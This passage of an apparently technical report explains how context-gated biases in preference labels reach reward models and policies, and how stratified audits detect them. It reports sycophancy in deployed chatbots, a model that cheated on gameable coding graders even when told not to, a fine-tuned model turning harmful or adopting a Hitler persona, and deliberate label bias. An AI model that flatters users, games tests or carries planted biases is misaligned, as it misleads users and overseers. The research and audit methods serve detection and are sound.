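Under Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's hypothesis about working conditions, people who spend long periods reading about abuse, self-harm or violence come to favour answers that offer comfort immediately. Such answers acknowledge the user's feelings in the first sentence, validate them without conditions, mirror the user's emotion and put off practical advice. The preference should appear mainly on prompts about distress, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all on neutral requests for information. The context that triggers the bias would therefore consist of both the topic of the prompt and the annotator's recent work.

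The strain could come from earlier assignments labelling harmful content, if workers move between that task and comparing answers. Their choices should then change after those assignments. The strain could also come from distressing preference prompts, in which case an annotator's choices should drift within a session as those prompts accumulate.

Dilution applies here too. Suppose strained annotators supply 20% of the labels, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. The overall shift is then 3 points, enough to raise a comforting answer's reward by about 0.12 if the answers were otherwise evenly matched.

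The idea is plausible. Researchers and journalists have documented psychological strain among content moderators and safety labellers, who often review large amounts of disturbing material with little support. There is much less public evidence about people who compare answers for preference data. Ghafouri and colleagues add that people often construct preferences on the spot from contextual cues, and that this is common in judgements about values.

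Image labelling offers some evidence of change within a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) draws on records of 2,571 people who each classified 200 images, with an average accuracy of 94.9%. One annotator was almost perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another did well for most of the session, declined in the second half and partly recovered. The researchers chose these annotators because their accuracy changed clearly, so the examples don't show how common such changes are. Someone who stops paying attention may just make more random errors, whereas the strain hypothesis requires a shift in one direction.

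To test the hypothesis, a company would need to link each label to an annotator and a time. It would also need a record of what the annotator had read, how long they had worked, when they took breaks and which tasks they had done before, and the dates when the guidelines, the models or the contractor's policies changed. Analysts could then check whether the same person's choices on similar prompts shifted with exposure. If the choices were stable after allowing for those other changes, that would count against the hypothesis.

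Even a clear shift would not prove that strain caused it, because the mix of tasks might have changed over the same period. An experiment comparing annotators under neutral and stressful conditions could settle the question, but Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that it might retraumatise participants. In their planned pilot, they will use three public versions of Tülu 3 to test whether they can measure the comforting style reliably. The pilot can't show where the style came from, since a company may simply have wanted a warm assistant. This route is still an untested hypothesis.

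### The UltraFeedback fault

Software can mislabel some records and leave the rest intact. UltraFeedback is a dataset in which an AI model scored other models' answers and wrote a critique of each. In November 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling software, sorted the records by the score of the chosen answer, read some of those at the top, and found answers with the maximum score of 10 whose critiques described them as very poor.

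An Argilla developer, dvsrepo (2023), reported the reason in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*: answers that should have received a score of 1 or less had ended up with 10 or another high score. A colleague then ran the critiques through a sentiment classifier, a program that judges whether a text is positive or negative. Of the more than 62,000 records examined, about 1,800, or roughly 3%, combined a top score with a negative critique. The number is approximate because the classifier made mistakes, such as rating one critique 99% positive even though it began by saying that the answer had not followed the instruction.

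The colleague's figures also show how an overall statistic hid the fault. Across 62,670 records, higher scores went with more positive critiques (a correlation of +0.35). Among the 9,964 highest-scoring records, higher scores went with more negative critiques (−0.60). Looking only at high scores normally weakens a positive correlation, but does not usually reverse it so strongly.

Argilla's documentation for Notus, a chatbot it trained on the revised data, contradicts Wu's statement, repeated in the previous section, that correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples. In the documentation, dvilasuero explains that Argilla used the average of UltraFeedback's separate ratings instead of the overall score. That change of method altered about half of the choices, while the bug itself affected about 2,000 examples.

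The fault fits the definition of a context-gated bias only partly. It corrupted labels only when the original score was very low, but that condition depends on the answer, not the prompt. If terrible answers received top scores whatever the user had asked, the dataset had a general bias towards terrible answers, which are rare. The bias would be context-gated if such answers clustered in certain kinds of prompts. In two examples from the discussion of the bug, models failed to play a bank's customer-service agent and to turn a scientific fact into a question. Both tasks are slightly unusual, but two examples cannot establish a pattern, and the discussion has no breakdown by topic.

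The fault reached the training data of a released model, Hugging Face's chatbot Zephyr. Notus, trained with the alternative ratings, beat Zephyr on AlpacaEval, an automated test that compares chatbots' answers. But the new ratings changed about half of the choices, so the result is weak evidence of how the 2,000 faulty ones affected Zephyr. That effect remains unknown, although the cause of the wrong labels is well established.

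A scoring rule can also favour one side in a particular context while working as its designers intended. UltraFeedback rates answers separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and following instructions, and a popular version reduces these ratings to one chosen and one rejected answer. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that this forces a choice between values when helpfulness conflicts with safety. Most prompts involve no such conflict, so the choice doesn't affect them. When there is a conflict, whether the choice is a bias depends on how the developer wants to resolve it.

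### When better answers share a quirk

Even careful annotators can pass a quirk on to the reward model if it comes with better answers. Suppose the model that writes travel answers gives better packing advice whenever it names Tarrowby. Annotators who ignore the brand and choose the better advice will usually choose the Tarrowby answer. Their labels follow quality, so w(travel) equals q(travel) and the departure d(travel) is zero. The reward model may still learn to reward the name, because the labels don't show whether annotators chose the answer for its advice or its brand.

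An audit that compared win rates with quality would rightly find no fault in these labels. Auditors would have to separate the advice from the brand to find the problem, for example by adding the brand name to poor answers and removing it from good ones. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) deliberately built a model whose quality and bias rose together on some prompts. This route therefore has experimental support, though not from a deployed product.

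People with access to the data could also introduce a context-gated bias on purpose.

### Deployed behaviour with no established cause

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please the user. The company's standard evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had generally looked good. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a broad change in behaviour, so ChatGPT's best-known training failure is not an example of a bias that appeared only in particular contexts and was diluted in the overall figures.

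Anthropic found a more uneven pattern in Claude. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used an AI model to grade about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the topic of 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Typical failures included agreeing that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side.

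Anthropic suggests two reasons for the high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations. Users often told Claude only their side of the story, and they pushed back on its answers more often, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% for other topics. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without it. If pushback had the same effect on every topic, the extra 6 points would add only about half a point to the rate of sycophancy. One-sided stories may explain much of the remaining gap. Preference labels that rewarded agreement on relationship questions could also have contributed, but Anthropic did not trace the behaviour to any part of its training data.

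## How much biased data does it take, and does the bias stay in its context?

A few hundred preference pairs can bias a reward model if little else in the data contradicts them. Whether the bias stays in its context depends partly on whether the reward model can detect that context from the prompt. Even if it can, training the policy may spread the biased behaviour to other contexts.

### What a reward model can learn about a context

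The reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can limit Tarrowby's bonus to travel questions. In the simplified dataset, where the brand won 75% of 1,000 travel pairs, that bonus is about 1.1 points.

Suppose instead that the 1,000 biased labels came from one contractor, who worked on the same mix of topics as everyone else, and that nobody recorded which labels were theirs. Nothing in the prompts would then distinguish the biased labels, so the reward model could fit only the overall win rate of 50.5%, which corresponds to a bias of about 0.02 points on every prompt. The same 250 surplus wins would therefore produce a very weak bias everywhere, rather than the strong bias they produce in one context when the prompt identifies it.

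Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't in the reward model's input. Their main test case was the Helpful and Harmless data, in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The input doesn't state which criterion applied, but the prompt usually indicates it, because most prompts in the harmless half try to provoke bad behaviour. They found that models trained on both halves scored responses to those prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary requests by helpfulness.

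To hide the criterion properly, the team had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the pairs by the opposite criterion. They then tested reward models on 187 pairs of replies to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe reply and a harmful one. A model trained only on helpfulness labels preferred the harmful reply in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained only on harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the one trained on the mixture.

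### Averaging by Borda count

When a prompt has more than two possible answers, the averaging can produce odd results. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is its average chance of winning against every answer in the set A, with a half for the comparison with itself:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} p(a,b).$$

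Here, p(a, b) is the share of labels that prefer a to b, pooled across all hidden contexts. The example below uses numbers from one of the paper's proofs. Three contractors label three answers to the Lisbon question, and the dataset doesn't record which contractor supplied each label.

| Contractor | Share of labels | Best answer | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | Tarrowby list | Plain list | One-line reply |
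| Second | 30% | Plain list | One-line reply | Tarrowby list |
| Third | 10% | One-line reply | Plain list | Tarrowby list |

The Tarrowby list beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and the plain list beats the one-line reply in 90%. The Borda counts are therefore

- Tarrowby list: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57
- Plain list: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60
- One-line reply: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5)/3 = 0.33

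The reward model ranks the plain list first, although the Tarrowby list wins 60% of the labeled comparisons between the two. The best-fitting scores are about 1.17 for the plain list, 1.03 for the Tarrowby list and 0 for the one-line reply, which gives the Tarrowby list a 46% chance of beating the plain list. This happens because the plain list beats the one-line reply so often. Without that reply, the Tarrowby list would have come first.

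A contractor could exploit the rule. If the first contractor's annotators pretended to prefer the one-line reply to the plain list, the plain list's count would drop to 0.40 and the Tarrowby list would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voters have long had this incentive to misreport their preferences under the Borda count.

Comparisons also leave out how much each answer matters to the people it affects. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that skip the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot mentions the grant less after training on their feedback, which helps most users slightly and harms the few who need the money.

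The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn at random from all possible answers, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. No real dataset meets these conditions, so the Borda count is only a guide to what a trained model will do.

### How few biased pairs can be enough

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how a reward model's preference for a format changes as biased pairs are added to its training data. They removed all pairs containing the format, either lists or bold text, from a set of UltraFeedback pairs. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen answer had the format and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They tested each reward model on 200 new pairs whose two answers differed only in the format.

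| Biased pairs added, as a share of the data | Preferred the list version | Preferred the bold version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had 71,600 pairs before the deletions, so 0.14% is at most about 100 pairs and 0.70% at most about 500.

These percentages make the effect look more surprising than it is. After the deletions, only the added pairs were informative about the format, and the answer with the format won all of them. If the data had also contained 500 evenly split pairs about lists, adding 500 biased ones would have produced a win rate of 75% instead of 100%. The two answers in each added pair also differed only in format, which gave the model an unusually clear signal.

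A rare feature in a narrow context nearly meets these conditions. Preference datasets contain many lists, but perhaps only a few dozen travel answers that name a particular brand of bag. A small biased batch could supply most of the evidence about that brand.

### How training amplifies a bonus

The RLHF penalty for drifting from the starting point is a weight λ multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the probabilities of the policy's answers have moved. The policy that best balances reward against this penalty has a simple form:

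$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)},$$

where π₀ is the starting policy and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a share p₀ of the starting policy's answers have a feature, and the reward model gives those answers a bonus b but otherwise scores them like the rest. The feature's odds are then multiplied by e^(b/λ), and its new rate is

$$p^* = \frac{p_0\, e^{b/\lambda}}{1 - p_0 + p_0\, e^{b/\lambda}}.$$

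If 10% of answers initially name Tarrowby, a 1-point bonus with a penalty weight of 0.5 raises the odds from 1:9 by a factor of e² (about 7.4), so the brand then appears in about 45% of answers. The next table varies the penalty weight and compares a 1-point bonus with the 0.02-point bonus that a hidden context might produce.

| Penalty weight | Rate with a bonus of 1 | Rate with a bonus of 0.02 |
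|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 45% | 10.4% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 0.01 | nearly 100% | 45% |
| 0.001 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Only the ratio of the bonus to the penalty weight matters, so if the penalty is weak enough, even a trivial bonus dominates. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, and many other features also affect reward, so the table is better read as showing the direction and strength of the training pressure than as a forecast.

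Answers with a feature usually differ from other answers in other ways as well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out the general condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. At the optimum, a feature becomes more common on a prompt exactly when the average of e^(r/λ) is higher for the starting policy's answers with the feature than for those without it. The exponential gives most weight to the highest scores, so a few very high-scoring answers that share a feature can make it more common even if answers with that feature score worse on average.

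The team tested a simpler version of this condition on questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a reply. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N sampling with a single reward model made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others, a difference that a single figure for all prompts would have partly hidden.

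Amplification is stronger when the policy keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary DPO, trained on one fixed batch of answers, with a version that went through three cycles of writing and scoring new answers. After one cycle on 20,000 prompts, the repeated version used bold text and lists about as much as ordinary DPO did after 60,000, and it used them even more after later cycles.

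### An experiment with better answers that carried a bias

*Alignment Tampering*, the experiment by Hahm and colleagues mentioned earlier, traced a bias from labels to policy. The team built a language model that tended to give helpful, safe answers when it mentioned "AI" and poor or harmful answers when it didn't. The model mentioned "AI" in 42.4% of its answers to prompts containing the words "can you" and 11.8% of its answers to other prompts. Those words appear in 20.06% of the prompts in Helpful and Harmless.

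GPT-4.1 then ranked four of the model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers became a preference pair. Only the chosen answer mentioned "AI" in 41.21% of pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.12%. This bias arose because the higher-quality answers tended to mention "AI", not because GPT-4.1 favored the word. When two answers had similar content, it chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time.

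People made much the same choices. Twenty participants recruited online each picked the best and worst of four answers to 50 prompts. In 36.05% of cases only the best answer had the bias, and in 1.31% only the worst did.

The team trained the policy with DPO and with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On 500 test prompts, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 0.194 to 1.00 under both methods. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 0.20 to 0.60. The answers also improved, so a developer who tracked only quality would have seen only an improvement.

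Further tests varied the link between bias and quality. When the biased answers were only slightly better, best-of-16 sampling raised the bias rate from 11.0% to 33.2%. When there was almost no difference in quality, the rate didn't rise. Other versions of the model promoted Nike, Tesla or Coca-Cola instead of mentioning "AI", and best-of-N sampling amplified those biases too.

Two things contributed to the rise to 100%. The reward model had learned to score the word "AI" higher, and it also scored better answers higher, which happened to contain the word. On pairs with similar content, it scored the "AI" version higher 76.9% of the time, by an average of 0.61 points. Among the answers that the policy wrote for best-of-N sampling, those with "AI" scored about 8.5 points higher, so most of that gap must reflect quality. Even reward models trained elsewhere, which penalized the word, selected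 more answers that contained it.

To isolate the effect of the labels, the team used the biased preference data to train two ordinary models, whose answers were no better when they mentioned "AI". At the point in training where answer quality was highest, PPO had raised the bias rate from 10.0% to 21.4% in one model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. These smaller rises are a better estimate of the effect of biased labels alone.

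Hahm and colleagues also mixed biased pairs into the original Helpful and Harmless data. Once such pairs made up 5% of the mixture, best-of-N sampling amplified the bias about as much as it did with the fully biased dataset. They also tried 3%. Zhang and colleagues needed far less biased data, but they deleted all competing evidence about the format and measured the reward model's preferences directly. The amount needed depends on what other evidence about the feature the data contains, so there is no single threshold.

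### Did the bias stay with the phrase?

The 500 test prompts came from Helpful and Harmless as a whole, so only about a fifth of them should have contained "can you". A bias rate of 100% means that the answers to all the other prompts were biased too. Best-of-16 sampling also spread the bias widely. Even if every answer to a "can you" prompt mentioned "AI", those answers would account for only 20 of the 60 percentage points, so about half of the answers to other prompts must have mentioned it too.

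Much of this spread happened before any training. The phrase appears in 20.06% of prompts, but 41.21% of pairs favoured the bias, so more than half of those pairs must have come from prompts without the phrase. The team formed each pair from the best and worst of several answers, which helps to explain this. If each answer to an ordinary prompt has an 11.8% chance of mentioning "AI", at least one of four answers will do so about 40% of the time, and that answer was usually among the best. The selection therefore turned a modest tendency in the answers into a strong pattern in the labels.

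The same thing happened with prompts from UltraFeedback, where only 4.08% of prompts contain the phrase and 30.33% of pairs favoured the bias. The experiment therefore shows a bias that was already present outside its context becoming universal, but it doesn't show what happens when the labels confine a bias to one context.

This bias was also not well hidden. Among pairs in which exactly one answer mentioned "AI", that answer won 99.7% of the time. Anyone who thought to count wins and losses for the word would have found the problem without dividing the data by context. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that training amplifies a bias, but much weaker evidence that aggregate statistics hide one. Hahm and colleagues say it remains an open question whether links between bias and quality like the one they built arise in normal training.

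### When a learned behaviour spreads

The fine-tuning experiments by Zhao and colleagues are a cleaner test of spread, because every training example for a behaviour came with the same system prompt. The team trained 120 versions of two small open models, covering four behaviours and 15 system prompts. They measured how well each behaviour stayed in its context by the difference between how often it appeared under the training prompt and how often it appeared under other prompts.

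How well the bias stayed in its context varied widely with the prompt and the behavior. After one model learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it did so in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under others, a gap of only 16.6 points. With a prompt describing a playful mentor, the gap was 61.9 points, so the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. But under the same playful prompt, the gap was only 26.0 points for sycophancy and 18.5 for cheating on coding tests.

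Zhao and colleagues explain the pattern with a default persona, the character a model shows when it has no system prompt. They argue that if a training prompt produces something close to that character, training changes the default itself, and the change appears everywhere. To test this, they measured how much each system prompt changed a model's internal activity before training. The larger the change, the better the behaviour later stayed in its context, with average correlations of 0.72 in one model and 0.59 in the other.

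Earlier training also affected whether the bias stayed in its context. In one test, the team first trained the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under other prompts. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8. Even sycophancy, an unrelated behaviour, became less confined to its context after the goblin training, with its gap falling from 20.7 points to 7.4. Companies train their models in many stages, so a behaviour that stays in its context in a fresh model might spread beyond it in a commercial one. OpenAI's goblins, which also appeared outside the Nerdy personality, are consistent with this.

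Cheating learned through reinforcement learning also spread beyond its training prompt. The team trained a model on programming problems with a grader it could fool, using a system prompt that described a programmer. The trained model cheated in 49.8% of its answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under a prompt that explicitly forbade cheating.

None of these experiments used preference labels, and every context was a system prompt. Zhao and colleagues say it is unknown whether the same pattern holds for contexts that a conversation implies, such as a topic. A travel bias might therefore spread more or less easily than these results suggest.

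Some behaviours appear mainly when a cue is present. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and the model began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. It did so 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts altered to resemble coding tasks. Testing only ordinary prompts would have revealed the problem but badly underestimated how often it occurred on the altered prompts.

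The cue that a model learns may also differ from the one its developers intended. In another experiment in *Conditional misalignment*, a model had learned to imitate Hitler alongside an instruction meant to contain the behaviour. The persona returned in response to similar instructions, unrelated prompts that shared only a few words with the original instruction, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters.

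## How is a stratified audit done when the contexts are known?

A stratified audit counts a feature's wins separately in each stratum, then tests whether the win rates differ between strata by more than chance would explain. The auditor has to know which conditions might matter, such as topic or vendor, but doesn't have to know which of them has a bias.

### Choosing features and strata

The auditor writes down the features and the strata before looking at any win rates, because with enough ways to divide the data, anyone can find a group of prompts in which a brand did well by chance. In *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026) advise that a difference analysed only because someone noticed it in the data should be treated as a hypothesis at best.

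An audit can stratify by the prompt's topic, language or system prompt, or by the label's annotator, vendor, batch or date. The model that wrote each answer is also worth recording, because a single model might have produced most of the answers that name Tarrowby. Controls help too; Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, for example, plan to compare answers to emotional prompts with answers to 50 neutral requests for information.

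Combining conditions quickly reduces the number of pairs in each stratum. Twenty topics in ten languages make 200 strata, so 50,000 informative pairs would give 250 each. Splitting each stratum by ten vendors would leave 25 pairs in each. It is usually better to test topic, language and vendor one at a time, and then only the combinations that somebody has a reason to suspect.

Software often assigns the topics, and people should check a sample of its work. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) describes such a check with six raters and 200 prompts. It reports 40 mismatches between the language model's topics and the raters', but 30 arose because the model used categories missing from the raters' list of four. The auditor and the software need to use the same list, because otherwise their disagreements are a poor measure of the software's accuracy.

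### Estimating the effect in each stratum

Suppose the Tarrowby auditor has 200 strata of 250 informative pairs, and four of them hold all 1,000 travel pairs. If the brand wins a share w of a stratum's n informative pairs, an approximate 95% interval is

$$w \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

A travel stratum with a win rate of 75% has an interval of about 70% to 80%. The formula fails for very small strata. For 9 wins out of 10, it gives an upper limit of 109%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 60% to 98%.

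The intervals are also too narrow if labels from the same annotator are correlated, as labels from the same contractor were in an earlier example. An auditor who knows which annotator produced each label can allow for this by resampling annotators, each with all their labels, instead of single labels.

For a brand name, 50% is a sensible baseline. Annotators often prefer lists for good reason, so an audit of lists should compare each stratum with the others instead.

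### Testing whether the effects are equal

Deeks and colleagues require a formal test of the difference between groups, and call it extremely misleading to compare them by checking which are significant on their own. If Tarrowby won 60% of 250 pairs about flights and 60% of 50 pairs about ferries, the z-scores would be 3.2 and 1.4, so only flights would pass the usual threshold, although the two win rates are identical. Surveys cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* found that only 6% to 43% of medical trial reports included the formal test, depending on the period.

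Cochran's Q tests all the strata at once. Training slides from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, give the formula

$$Q = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{(w_i - \bar{w})^2}{SE_i^2},$$

where w_i is the win rate in stratum i, SE_i is its standard error, and w̄ is the average of the rates, weighted by 1/SE_i². If the true rates are all equal, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. For 200 strata, Q would then average 199 and exceed 233 only 5% of the time. The four travel strata add about 245, for an expected total of about 444, so the test would almost certainly detect them.

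Q often misses real differences when strata are few or small, but with plenty of data it detects even small ones. If the true win rates in these 200 strata varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, Q would exceed 233 about 95% of the time. Real preferences probably vary at least that much between topics for good reasons, so an auditor can learn little from a significant Q in a large dataset without looking at which strata produced it.

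Logistic regression can test one suspected context while allowing for other differences between the answers. For a pair of answers A and B, let f be 1 if only A has the feature, −1 if only B has it, and 0 otherwise. Let t be 1 for travel prompts and 0 for the rest, and let ℓ be A's length minus B's. The model is

$$\ln\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \beta f + \gamma\,(f \times t) + \lambda \ell.$$

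Here, β is the effect of naming Tarrowby outside travel, and γ, the coefficient of the interaction term, is the extra effect on travel questions. The hypothesis that travel does not gate the bias is γ = 0. If the answers don't differ in length, Tarrowby's data give a β of 0 and a γ of ln 3, or 1.10, with a 95% interval from 0.95 to 1.24. Pairs in which f is 0 provide no information about the brand's effect, but they help to estimate λ, the effect of length.

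Statisticians often warn that interactions need far more data than overall effects. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) considers data split evenly into two groups, where the difference between the groups has twice the standard error of the overall effect. If the difference is also half as large as the overall effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many observations.

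A gated bias reverses this reasoning, because the difference between groups is much larger than the overall effect. For Tarrowby, the gap between travel and other prompts is 25 points, while the overall shift is half a point. If a context holds a share p of the pairs, the standard error of the gap is 1/√(p(1−p)) times that of the overall rate. This is a factor of 2 for an even split and about 7 for a context with 2% of the pairs. Tarrowby's gap is 50 times as large as the overall shift and its standard error is about 7 times as large, so its z-score is about 7 times as high.

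That advantage shrinks if the annotators also favour the brand elsewhere. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* therefore bases its sample sizes on whether an effect reverses, disappears or only weakens in the other group. A test with too little data can also mislead by finding no difference between groups, which *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes as "a false sense of consistency".

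### The Mantel-Haenszel trap

An auditor who knows about Simpson's paradox may reach for the Mantel-Haenszel estimate, a standard way to adjust for strata. In each stratum, it compares the odds of winning for two kinds of answer, such as those that name Tarrowby and those that name a rival. It then combines the strata into a single odds ratio:

$$OR_{MH} = \frac{\sum_i a_i d_i / N_i}{\sum_i b_i c_i / N_i}.$$

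In stratum i, a and b are Tarrowby's wins and losses, c and d are its rivals' wins and losses, and N is the sum of all four. In the earlier table, Tarrowby did better than its rivals in both contexts but worse overall. The unadjusted odds ratio for that table is 0.72, while the Mantel-Haenszel estimate is 1.59, which correctly puts Tarrowby ahead.

The estimate fails when the strata really differ. Suppose each context has 500 comparisons for Tarrowby and 500 for its rivals.

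| | Tarrowby wins | Rivals win | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 375 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 3 |
| School bags | 125 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1/3 |
| Mantel-Haenszel estimate | | | 1 |

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, but the labels contain two strong preferences. The auditor divided the data by context but then averaged the results, so the two preferences cancelled out. The Breslow-Day test would detect this because it checks whether the odds ratios are equal across contexts. Its statistic here is 133, above the significance threshold of 3.84.

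*Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015) reports that Mantel and Haenszel denied assuming a constant odds ratio, but argues that their estimate is useful only if the ratios are roughly stable across strata. A related version combines differences in rates instead of odds ratios. *Clarifying the Role of the Mantel-Haenszel Risk Difference Estimator* (2024) notes that when the difference varies across strata, it has been unclear what this version estimates. Deeks and colleagues warn that such an average may describe an effect that "does not actually exist in any population". An audit that reports an adjusted average should therefore report the estimate for each stratum beside it.

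### Correcting for 200 tests

The auditor tests each stratum to find out which are unusual. At the usual z-score threshold of about 2, some 10 of 200 unbiased strata would look significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction described earlier lowers the permitted error rate to 0.025% per stratum, which raises the threshold to about 3.66. The four travel strata each have a z-score of about 7.9, so the audit catches them all.

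The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one, in position k, that is no larger than 0.05k/m. The auditor then flags that stratum and every stratum before it. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged strata to about 5%, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The threshold drops to about 3.3 with four strongly biased strata and would drop to about 2.6 with 40. Benjamini-Hochberg suits a first pass, when someone will examine every flag anyway, but Bonferroni is the better choice for a published accusation against a vendor.

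The smallest bias an audit can reliably find depends on the threshold and the number of informative pairs. For an 80% chance of detection, the shift has to be about

$$d = \frac{z_{\text{threshold}} + 0.84}{2\sqrt{n}}.$$

| Informative pairs in the stratum | Smallest shift found when testing one stratum | Smallest shift found when testing 200 strata |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 points | 32 points |
| 100 | 14 points | 23 points |
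| 250 | 9 points | 14 points |
| 1,000 | 4 points | 7 points |
| 2,000 | 3 points | 5 points |

With 250 pairs per stratum, the Tarrowby audit would probably miss a brand that won 60% of the time in one stratum. Checking 32 features in all 200 strata takes 6,400 tests and raises the threshold to 4.5, but this increases the smallest detectable shift only from 14 points to 17. Halving the number of pairs instead would increase it to 20.

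### When the strata don't match the context

The Tarrowby audit worked because travel questions filled whole strata. Suppose instead that the auditor's topics are broader, so the travel questions are spread over 16 strata and make up a quarter of each. The brand then wins 56% of the pairs in those strata, which gives a z-score of about 2.0. Each stratum has about a 5% chance of reaching the 3.66 needed to flag it. Travel questions would have to make up more than half of a stratum for the audit to have an 80% chance of flagging it.

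Cochran's Q does better here because it adds up many weak signals. It would be significant about four times in five, although it wouldn't identify travel as the cause. But Q also fails if the strata don't separate the contexts. If the auditor divides the data into 200 weekly batches with the same mix of topics, the brand's expected win rate is 50.5% in every batch, so a clean audit by batch can't rule out bias within a topic.

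Strata can also be impure because the software that assigns prompts to them makes mistakes. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) searched three public preference collections for prompts in African American English or Singlish, using programs that recognise grammatical features. The programs flagged between 0.64% and 0.81% of prompts. Experts checked 18 flagged examples and confirmed only 3. One program, which looked for multiple negation, was right in 1 of 11 cases.

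Eighteen examples are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but they are enough to show how much an impure stratum can weaken an audit. If only one prompt in six belongs in the stratum, a 25-point bias among the real dialect prompts looks like a 4-point bias. The number of pairs needed to detect the bias grows with the square of the dilution, in this case from about 80 to about 2,900. Spending twenty minutes reading a stratum's prompts may therefore help more than collecting thousands of extra labels.

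### Small strata

Small strata produce extreme results by luck. A hierarchical model steadies them by treating the true win rates as draws from a common distribution and pulling each estimate towards the average:

$$\tilde{w}_i = \bar{w} + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + SE_i^2}\,(w_i - \bar{w}).$$

Here, τ is the standard deviation of the true rates, about 3.5 points in the Tarrowby data. If the brand wins 17 of 25 pairs in a tiny stratum, the model lowers the estimated rate from 68% to about 52%, because 25 pairs provide only weak evidence.

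The same model pulls the estimate for a travel stratum with 250 pairs from 75% down to 64%, which hides nearly half of a real bias. The usual version assumes that the true rates follow a bell curve, but here 196 strata have a true rate of 50% and four have a true rate of 75%. A distribution with heavier tails would shrink those four less. An auditor can use the model's estimates to decide which small strata to look at first, but should report the raw rates as well.

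More data is a better remedy. Suppose an auditor can examine 50,000 informative pairs drawn from a much larger collection. A random draw would include only 50 from a language that supplies 0.1% of the pairs, enough to find a bias of 32 points. Taking 250 from each of 200 strata would find a bias of 14 points in that language with the same total number of pairs. In a language that supplies 2% of the pairs, the sample would fall from 1,000 to 250, and the smallest detectable bias would rise from 7 points to 14. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on preference learning, describes a compromise that sets a minimum sample for each stratum and allocates the rest for efficiency.

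To compute an overall figure from such a sample, the auditor has to weight the strata by their real shares. Oversampling also can't create original labels, so if the collection holds only 50 informative pairs in the rare language, the auditor would have to ask the same vendor to label more.

### When answer length changed the conclusion

Stratifying overturned a conclusion in a study of AI judges, which are models that compare answers in place of people. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) showed three judges the same correct answer twice, once as plain text and once with a Markdown bullet in front. The judges had to pick the version that was more faithful to a source. Since the words were identical, they had no reason to prefer either.

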